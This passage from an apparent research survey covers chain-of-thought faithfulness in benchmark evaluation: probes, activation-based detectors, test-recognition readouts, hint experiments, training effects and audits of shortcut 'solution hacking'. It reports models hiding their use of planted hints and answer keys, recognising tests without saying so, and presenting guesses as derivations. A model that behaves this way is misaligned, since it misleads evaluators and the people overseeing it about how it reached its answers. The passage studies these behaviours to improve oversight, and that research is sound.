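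Internal readouts can also lag behind the reasoning. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a Qwen model solved a problem whose answer is 16. The internal signal for the answer jumped from 0 to 1 only when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, after the step that contained the inference. The readout had probably detected the answer's token, not whether the model had solved the problem.

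Probes make errors too. Boppana and colleagues' probe matched R1's final answer 88% of the time on MMLU, averaged over positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time matched it 32% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. With only the simpler probe, they would have missed the early answers, so a probe's failure to find information does not show that the information is absent.

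A more powerful probe may have the opposite problem of working out the answer itself from what the activations contain about the question. The researchers tested for this by training a probe on random labels, and it predicted R1's answers no better than chance. This control is weak, because random labels contain no pattern that would help any probe on new questions. Forced answering is better evidence because it needs no trained probe, and it gave a similar contrast between MMLU and GPQA. It also guards against errors caused by probes transferring poorly between benchmarks. The researchers trained their probes only on MMLU, and on GPQA the probes' accuracy fell to 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS.

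### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

A probe for the final answer shows when the answer becomes readable in the model's activations, but an evaluator would prefer a detector that labels a given trace as faithful or not. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one called VERITAS. It relies on the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce later.

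The researchers started with questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace. They divided each trace into five equal phases and averaged the activations in each phase, layer by layer. They then subtracted the unfaithful averages from the faithful ones and used the lens to turn the differences into words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, VERITAS measures how closely the activations match these words in each layer and phase, and how the match changes along the way. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

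The table gives results with activations from Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful traces labelled correctly and the share of unfaithful traces labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter language model that read the text, and a stronger judge would probably have done better.

| Dataset | Judge | Early answering | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
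| TruthfulQA | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| AQuA | 0.673 | 0.578 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 0.444 | 0.505 | 0.641 |
| BonaFide (wrong hints) | 0.581 | 0.537 | 0.852 |

On TruthfulQA, 109 of the 389 traces were labeled "unfaithful". If VERITAS were 77% accurate on both kinds of trace, it would flag about 84 of those 109 and about 64 of the 280 faithful ones, so only 57% of the traces it flagged would be unfaithful.

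The labels are a larger problem. Those for the first four datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, in which two experts in language-model reasoning judged whether each trace was faithful and discussed the cases where they disagreed or lacked confidence. They could not observe how the model had reached its answer, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the trace. The most common were skipped steps and explanations that covered only evidence favouring the answer.

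The annotators' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but they could agree about how a trace looks and still be wrong about what produced it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the labels measure plausibility. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound while so little of a model's computation is visible. Annotators would probably label a neat derivation as faithful even if the model wrote it to support a memorized answer, which is the case evaluators most need to catch.

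Most of the activations also come from a model that didn't write the trace. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models wrote the *FaithCoT-Bench* traces. Wang and colleagues fed these traces to Qwen3-4B and to Llama-3.1-8B, which had written some of them, and recorded the activations as each model read them. For traces by the other models, VERITAS therefore measures how a different model processes the text. This may help to predict how experts would label a trace, but it can't reveal whether GPT-4o-mini used a leaked answer key without mentioning it.

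The BonaFide labels are better grounded, because they come from an experiment in which every model had followed a wrong hint. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. VERITAS did best on this dataset, but it may partly have been detecting whether the trace mentioned the hint, since the activations encode the trace's text.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. Probes on the activations at the answer detected this most consistently across tasks. Monitors that read the trace could match them only when the reliance produced a mismatch in the text, as it did in mathematics. On questions from a new domain, detection mostly held up for mathematics but got worse for question answering. An evaluator could train such a probe with planted answer keys and then use it to look for reliance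 on real ones, but would have to check that it still worked on her benchmark.

### Test recognition that the text leaves out

Probes can detect only what researchers train them to predict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no such target. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They judged a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original.

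The researchers used these descriptions of internal states to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was taking a test. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's response and had a language model check the 50 corresponding descriptions for references to a test or benchmark. They flagged the transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them 97% of the time.

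The researchers applied this method to seven safety tests and nine capability tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. Some descriptions named the benchmark. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" refers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% of problems on that benchmark. The rate was under 1% for conversations on Claude.ai whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

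For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude for programming. Both flags were understandable because the conversations were about designing tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Rates just above 5% are therefore hard to distinguish from noise, whereas 26% is far above that floor.

Nobody can check these readouts against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether the readouts changed as expected. They rewrote prompts from 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, for example by turning a GPQA chemistry question into a chat message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise. Changing the activations towards or away from test recognition raised or lowered the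 flagged share, respectively, on all six tests they tried.

The descriptions often include invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the transcript, so the researchers put more trust in themes that recur across tokens. The percentages do not estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On a safety test about blackmail, the readouts flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even tokens next to a written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

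The result shows that a trace can leave out information about the item that the model's internal states contained. The researchers did not test whether recognizing SWE-bench Verified helped Claude fix the bugs, so the result does not show that this information affected the answer. A model that can name a benchmark was probably trained on text about it, but it could have learned the format without memorizing any solutions.

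Only Anthropic could run this analysis on Opus 4.6, because outsiders can't see a closed model's activations. Anthropic released its code and trained versions for several open models, so others can test the method but not apply it to Claude. VERITAS reads a closed model's trace through an open model, which yields the open model's activations. To compare a closed model's trace with its internal states, an evaluator therefore needs the developer to share access or to run the comparison and publish the results.

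## How faithfulness varies with task difficulty, model size and training

An evaluator who can't run these experiments on a closed model may have to rely on results from other models and questions. Whether those results carry over depends on what makes traces more or less faithful. Researchers have studied how faithfulness varies with model size, question difficulty and training. Much of the apparent disagreement among their findings comes from differences in how they measured faithfulness.

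### Larger models and unchanged answers

Lanham and colleagues compared a family of Anthropic assistant models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They expected larger models to rely less on their traces, since a model that can already answer a question gains little from writing out the steps. To save computation, they measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without a trace, which is a cruder test than the area over the curve (AOC).

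The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than any other model on six of them. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a trace, so Lanham and colleagues suspected that these models could not yet use one. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and models changed their answers less often on easy sums than on hard ones.

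Lanham and colleagues concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a weaker model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. If so, reasoning traces would be least useful for the models whose benchmark scores attract the most attention.

This conclusion treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, but a model that is accurate both with and without a trace must give the same answer most of the time. If a model gets a share $p$ of the questions right without a trace and a share $q$ right with one, both answers are right on at least $p + q - 1$ of the questions. The 175-billion-parameter model scored about 96% on ARC Easy either way, so its answers had to match on at least about 92% of the questions, whether or not its traces were faithful.

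Weak models can also give matching answers for a reason unrelated to their traces. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2, and Pythia DPO. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, got about a quarter of the AQuA questions right, which is close to chance. It gave the same answer with and without a trace on 99.6% of all the questions because it nearly always picked the same letter.

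The same tendency gave this model a perfect score on TruthfulQA without chain-of-thought, because the correct option was always A in the version Bentham and colleagues used. When they shuffled the options, the model's accuracy fell to 26%.

### A correction for answer-order bias

To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues measured how often a model picks the same letter after the options have changed places. Let $a_0(x)$ be the letter the model chooses for question $x$ without a trace, $a_1(x)$ the letter it chooses with one, and $\tilde{x}$ the same question with its options shuffled. Over a set of questions $D$, the original measure $U$, the correction $N$ and the normalized measure are:

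$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}[a_0(x) = a_1(x)], \qquad N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}[a_0(x) = a_0(\tilde{x})], \qquad U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A higher score means the answers changed less, which counts as less faithful. The table gives worked examples for three hypothetical models on four-option questions.

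| Model | Same answer with and without a trace ($U$) | Same letter after shuffling ($N$) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The correction gives the model that always picks A the same score as the random guesser, as it should. When Bentham and colleagues applied it to the Pythia family, most of the high scores for small models disappeared. Across all their models and benchmarks, the normalized score also tracked accuracy closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.74. For the original measure it was 0.025. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.)

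Because of this correlation, Bentham and colleagues doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all. Some of the correlation comes from the formula, because an accurate model follows the right answer to its new letter when the options are shuffled, which lowers $N$ and raises the score. But the correlation was even stronger ($R^2$ of 0.86) when they dropped the correction and shuffled the options between the runs with and without a trace. Either way, the measure mostly reflects whether a model already knows the answer.

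They also object that, if accuracy implied unfaithfulness, capable models would have to reason differently from people on every task they do well.

Lanham and colleagues' finding partly holds. On the harder grade-school science questions of ARC Challenge, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without a trace on 67%, 71% and 76% of questions. But on AQuA the rate fell with size, from 46% to 40% to 39%, and only the largest model gained much from writing a trace (26% correct without, 35% with). So a larger model doesn't always depend less on its trace. The FLAN-T5 results add little, partly because the published table lists identical figures for the 77-million and 11-billion-parameter models on both ARC benchmarks, which looks like an error.

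Experiments with hints also provide little evidence that faithfulness simply rises or falls with model size. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a monitor read traces from Qwen3 models and judge whether a cue had changed the answer. The monitor scored 35% on both the 4-billion and the 235-billion-parameter models, on a measure that combines detections and false alarms.

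### Hard questions and hints that take work to read

Chen and colleagues found that traces were less faithful on harder questions, the opposite of what one would expect if models depend on their traces more when a task is hard for them. According to Anthropic's summary of their work, models were on average less likely to mention a hint when the question was more difficult. In one of their training experiments, the mention rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, which has harder, graduate-level questions.

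One possible reason is that hard questions leave more room for the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe. Working through a quantum chemistry problem involves more uncertain choices that a hint can influence than naming a capital city does. On a hard question, the model is also less likely to have a firm answer that conflicts with the hint and forces it to explain a change of mind.

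METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a far more reassuring result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers first repeated Anthropic's test and got matching results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then changed the questions and the hints, which they call clues.

The new questions were difficult mathematics problems with integer answers, which a model could not easily guess. The researchers kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts when given no clue. If it then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

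They also wrote 131 clues of varying complexity. One was a log entry from a software project that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of mock Latin. Another was an email exchange in which the answer was 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. For each clue, they estimated how often the model could work out the answer without writing anything. They called a clue trivial if the model managed this at least 99% of the time, and said it required a trace if the model managed this 1% of the time or less.

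Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a reasoning trace to use, there were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on a looser standard than Anthropic's. A trace passed if it either acknowledged the clue or included every major step of working it out. In an example METR invented, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. If the model claimed to have seen the multiplication in a dream and then did the arithmetic, its trace would pass because it includes the steps, even though the model's account of where they came from is false. When METR counted only traces that acknowledged the clue, the models did not pass reliably even on complex clues.

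### Why both results can hold

Chen and colleagues varied the difficulty of the question, whereas METR varied the difficulty of using the hint. METR tested three of Anthropic's hints (the professor's opinion, the metadata field and the leaked grading code) and found that every model could get the answer from them without a reasoning trace. Moving such a hint from an MMLU question to a GPQA question does not make the hint harder to use, even though the question is harder to solve.

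Suppose the tank problem is too hard for the model. If the header reads "key: B", the model can copy the letter and has no intermediate results to write down. If the header contains a short program that outputs the correct option, the model may need to work through it line by line. METR's result suggests that this work would then appear in the trace, perhaps without any mention of the header.

The simplest shortcuts are therefore the least likely to appear in a model's chain of thought. A model can copy a plain answer key or recall an answer from training without writing out any steps. A shortcut that requires several steps, such as finding a file, decoding it and matching its entries to the questions, is more likely to appear.

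Whether a clue requires a trace also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 could multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps in most of Baherwani and colleagues' trials, so a clue involving such a multiplication might require a trace from an older model but not from this one. METR's reassurance could therefore weaken as models improve, unless the clues also become harder.

METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue when the trace did not disclose it. As the reader, OpenAI's o3 was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It detected clue use in 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. Its detection rate was about 99% even when the clue was trivial.

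These rates probably overstate how often a reader could detect clue use on an ordinary benchmark. The clue-using runs all came from problems the model could not solve, so their traces would often lack a derivation of the right integer, while the honest runs came from problems it could sometimes solve. On a multiple-choice question, or one just beyond its ability, the model could more easily write a convincing argument for the hinted answer.

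METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Such a prompt might make a model more open about using the clues. METR reports that its results held when it made modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

### Reasoning models and the reward for a good-looking trace

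Training affects both whether a model relies on its trace and what it writes there. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared three reasoning models with ordinary models that also wrote out their reasoning before answering. They planted cues in MMLU questions, and a judge model counted a trace as mentioning the cue only if it described the cue's effect on the answer, not if it merely repeated the cue's text. The table gives the mention rates.

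| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black squares | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. But when the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model, reasoning or non-reasoning, gave this as the reason for changing its answer.

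Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from what training rewards. Developers of ordinary models typically score the reasoning along with the answer, using a reward model trained to predict which responses people will prefer. The reward model has no information about whether a cue changed the answer, so it may score an admission as if it were made up. People may also prefer a confident argument to a hesitant one. R1's developers mainly used outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer. It doesn't penalize admitting the use of a cue, and writing down everything relevant may help the model get the answer right.

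To test part of this explanation, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses to the same question, one that acknowledged the cue and one that did not. GPT-4o strongly preferred the response without the acknowledgment for every model and cue they tested. They call this evidence indirect because GPT-4o stood in for reward models they could not access. The reasoning models also differ from their ordinary counterparts in ways other than their rewards, such as longer traces, which give them more chances to mention a cue.

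### How far outcome-based training goes

If rewarding only the answer makes models more open, more of this training might make their traces more faithful. Chen and colleagues tested this by training an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems. They expected it to rely more on its trace and so to mention hints more often.

Outcome-based training at first raised the rate at which the model mentioned hints, with relative increases of 63% on one benchmark and 41% on the other. The rate then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA. This fits Chua and Evans's explanation, since outcome-based training removes a penalty for mentioning a hint but does not directly reward it.

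The same training can also teach a model to use shortcuts it doesn't report. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks what increases cancer risk and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is the right answer without mentioning the hint.

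These hints were wrong, and Redwood's models mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones. In this experiment, however, one trace switched from the correct answer to the hinted one without giving a reason. This may be because training had reinforced the habit of following the hint, so the model didn't need to justify it. Redwood's models had not been rewarded for following the particular hints they saw.

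If a model learns in training that a certain kind of checker accepts a trick, it may use that trick on a similar benchmark with the same flaw, and its trace may look like ordinary work. Mention rates from models that encounter a hint for the first time would then overstate how often models disclose such tricks.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

Rewarding answers is not enough, so a developer could reward the trace for being informative. Hase and Potts do this with counterfactual simulation training. In this method, a trace is faithful if it helps a reader predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question (a counterfactual).

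For planted cues, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key, and answers it again without the cue.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state the cue's influence. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
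4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

All the questions had two options, so if the cue changed the answer, the simulator only had to predict the other option. Hase and Potts scored the results by the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced answers.

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}}$$

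A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because the simulator would flag every answer as influenced. After training, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards. After training, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced answers. The score also improved on cues and datasets not used in training.

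Model size mattered more after training than before. Training raised the score of Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model from 35% to 70%, and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 35% to 61%. Telling a model to be faithful helped much less than training it, and increasing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference.

### Mentions and faithful traces

A method that rewrites traces to mention cues might teach a model to include such mentions without making the rest of its trace more accurate. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks it wasn't wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion and then argued that the matter was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your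 perspective."

The new trace correctly indicates that the model would have condemned the act if the woman had not given her opinion. It also describes the model reaching one verdict and then giving it up, which may not have happened. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found reasoning models that strongly favoured the hinted answer before they wrote any reasoning, even when the trace later credited the hint. A trace can therefore be right that a cue affected the answer while the reasoning around it is made up.

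Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace may still be faithful if it doesn't mention a cue. Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either, and this matters more once developers train models to mention cues. A mention rate of 90% would then be evidence about the cues the model has learned to report, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the trace.

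The trained model rarely mentions a cue that didn't affect its answer, so it does more than add a stock disclosure. However, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, and only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. The model might therefore still fail to report a leak that rules out wrong answers.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points on average and not at all on MMLU. They found no transfer between this training and training on cues. In the tank problem, an evaluator wants to know whether the trace predicts how the model would do with other numbers, and general changes are closer to that than cues are.

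The method needs a run without the influence, so it also can't train a model to report that it memorized a benchmark item.

Some developers avoid training traces directly because training that made traces shorter, more readable or more consistent in style might stop them from reflecting the reasoning that produced the answer (The Decoder, *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, 2026). Counterfactual simulation training does train the trace directly, with the aim of making it more informative, but a developer who used it would have to check the result with tests other than the one used in training.

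### What evaluators can see of current models

A model that could control what it writes in its trace could hide its use of a shortcut. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports that the frontier models it tested followed instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain words, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger open-weight models complied somewhat more often, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the rate. For one small model, it fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would report this measure for future frontier models, and repeated its commitment not to train their traces directly.

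This is reassuring about deliberate concealment. It is less relevant to a copied answer key, because the models in the hint experiments omitted hints without being told to.

Evaluators outside the developer often can't read the full trace. Users of the newest closed models see only a summary of the reasoning, as Redwood's researchers found when they ran their hint experiment. Young found that final answers leave out most mentions of a hint, which gives some idea of how much a reader can lose without the full text, although he did not test summaries.

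*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports wide variation between models in how often words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer, with 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of these cases may be artifacts, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can turn up by chance in a trace thousands of tokens long. A summary of the trace might keep more of the reasoning than the final answer does, since its purpose is to describe that reasoning. But if the summary doesn't mention a leaked answer key, the evaluator can't tell whether the model never wrote about the key or the summary left it out.

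## Audits that read traces to check benchmark scores

Several groups have nevertheless used written reasoning to check real benchmark scores. They read what models wrote while answering, without planting hints or editing traces, and looked for signs that a correct answer had not come from the ability under test. The largest of these audits labelled thousands of solutions to science and mathematics problems, while others began with a single odd line in a trace.

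### What counts as a shortcut solution

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that reach the correct answer but replace an essential step with something experts would not accept as a way of using the ability the item tests. They call this solution hacking. To apply the definition, an auditor asks three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step the item is meant to test, as opposed to an incidental one?
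2. Does it bypass the ability, or use it by another valid route?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Testing a candidate answer can be sound in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched and stopped, without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, a model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, and used the equation to rule out other metals, so unlike the first, it showed that its answer had to be right.

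In an even clearer example from physics, the model was supposed to use the law of elasticity to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. It got stuck on the tensions, wrote "let's recall known fact", gave the correct shape (a parabola) and added a two-line justification.

The main mathematics example is more debatable. The model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because the model searched numerically instead of using the intended number-theoretic derivation, which they don't describe. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves the answer is correct. Their rules allow candidate testing when it is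 an accepted method and the check is conclusive. Whether this solution is a shortcut depends on what the problem's author meant to test, which benchmarks rarely record.

The audit of Putnam solutions covered guesses presented as proofs, whereas Ren and colleagues also count guesses that the model openly admits. One solution includes the line "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

### Expert labels and the judge

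The researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer problems from Olympiad-level sources and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult questions written by specialists. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field then labelled 300 of the solutions without seeing any automatic verdict. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label, so the researchers could not measure how often two experts would agree.

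Ren and colleagues used these labels to tune a panel of three judge models, the same three that had written the solutions. The panel flags a solution if two of the three vote to do so. A model never judges its own work, so for solutions by a panel member the other two must both agree. The judges see the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. The published error rates imply these counts for the 293 solutions they cover:

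| | Experts found a shortcut | Experts found it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Panel flagged it | 63 | 32 |
| Panel did not flag it | 40 | 158 |

The judges miss many shortcuts because they accept text that looks like a derivation. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but the expert calculated that the number is 23² × 1867. The judges do worst in chemistry, where they missed more than half of the shortcuts, because detecting one can require calculating the mass fractions of rival compounds.

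Checking for incorrect steps does not reliably detect shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be carried out without error. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on solutions with correct answers. It passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the sound solutions for minor errors.

### Shortcut rates on easy and hard problems

The panel flagged very few solutions to textbook problems and many solutions to harder ones.

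| Problems | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common textbook problems | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% | 37.4% |

Difficulty explains only part of the rise, because the rows include different models. The textbook row uses only strong models, while the two harder rows pool eleven models, including GPT-4.1, which the researchers added as a deliberately weak reference. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

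These percentages also include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a shortcut solution requires a correct answer. For GPT-4.1, the panel flagged 60.4% of all solutions, but only about 7% of the flagged ones had earned a point, so the rest did not inflate the model's score.

The form of the answer seems to matter too. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that an integer or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula, but they treat this as a pattern and don't claim to have shown that it causes the difference.

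### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

To find out how much shortcuts add to a score, the researchers recalculated accuracy without them. Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) is the share of items on which the answer is correct and the panel did not flag the solution:

$$\text{DAA} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct answers flagged})$$

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the Olympiad-level and HLE problems correctly. The panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers, so its DAA is 48.1% × 0.79, or 38.0%. The table gives the figures for seven of the eleven models.

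| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3 has the highest DAA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from fifth to second. Gemini's rise may partly reflect the flagging rule, because Gemini is a panel member and both other judges had to agree before its solutions were flagged. Any two of the three judges could flag Kimi-K3's solutions, so its lead over GPT-5.5 does not have this problem.

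DAA gives no credit for an item solved by a shortcut, even if the model could have solved it properly. Ren and colleagues tested for this possibility by changing the instructions for the three panel models on hard problems. In the strictest version, the model had to name a method, derive the answer by that method alone, and mark each key step as derived or guessed, or else reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

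Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. DAA fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The researchers conclude that most of the lost score came from shortcuts, because the models did not replace them with proper derivations. But the drop in DAA accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost, so the instruction also seems to have suppressed some properly derived solutions. A milder version, which permitted enumeration where the problem called for it, cut accuracy by 1.7 points and left DAA almost unchanged, at 35.1%.

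On Olympiad-level mathematics, one version raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%. Ren and colleagues interpret this as models switching to honest derivations on problems they can solve. But the instruction also said that only a derivation would earn credit, so some models may have written a better-looking argument around a guessed answer, which the panel might not detect because it sees only the text.

### Whether the rates are lower bounds

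Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 shortcuts in the labelled solutions and raised only 32 false alarms. But the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are. The panel flagged 61% of the expert-confirmed shortcuts and 17% of the sound solutions. If a share $p$ of some other set of solutions are shortcuts, and these error rates still hold, the panel would flag:

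$$0.61\,p + 0.17\,(1 - p)$$

The panel would flag 39% of solutions if half were shortcuts, and 21% if a tenth were. Missed shortcuts and false flags cancel out when about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, and below that the panel overcounts them. About a third of its flags on the labelled solutions (32 of 95) were false.

These error rates can't hold everywhere, though. At those rates, the panel would flag 17% of solutions even if none used shortcuts, but it flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions and 12.3% of Kimi-K3's. The labelled sample probably exaggerates the false alarms because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, and a sound solution that looks suspicious to one judge is likely to look suspicious to another.

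An appendix contains better evidence for the lower bound. Experts found shortcuts in 62.6% of the solutions that the earlier judge had flagged and in 20.7% of those it had cleared. Oversampling flagged solutions does not distort these shares. When Ren and colleagues applied such shares to all the solutions from the three panel models, separately for each model and subject, the estimated shortcut rate rose in every subject, including from about 13% to 22% in physics.

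This supports the claim for those three models, but experts did not label solutions from the other eight. The error rates also come only from solutions where two judges had to agree. For the other models, including GPT-5.5, two votes out of three are enough, which should produce fewer misses and more false alarms.

The uncertainty for GPT-5.5 is therefore larger than the gap between models in the table. If the panel catches 61% of the shortcuts among GPT-5.5's correct answers and wrongly flags 17% of the rest, a flag rate of 21.0% means that about 9% of the correct answers are shortcuts, for a DAA of about 44%. If instead 66% of the flagged solutions and 20% of the others are shortcuts, as in the labelled sample, the share of shortcuts is about 30% and the DAA about 34%. Both calculations use the same 293 labels, and the published 38.0% lies between their results. The audit gives good reason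 to think that shortcuts raise scores on hard problems, but it does not establish a particular model's adjusted score to within a few points.

### Shortcuts that leave a proper derivation

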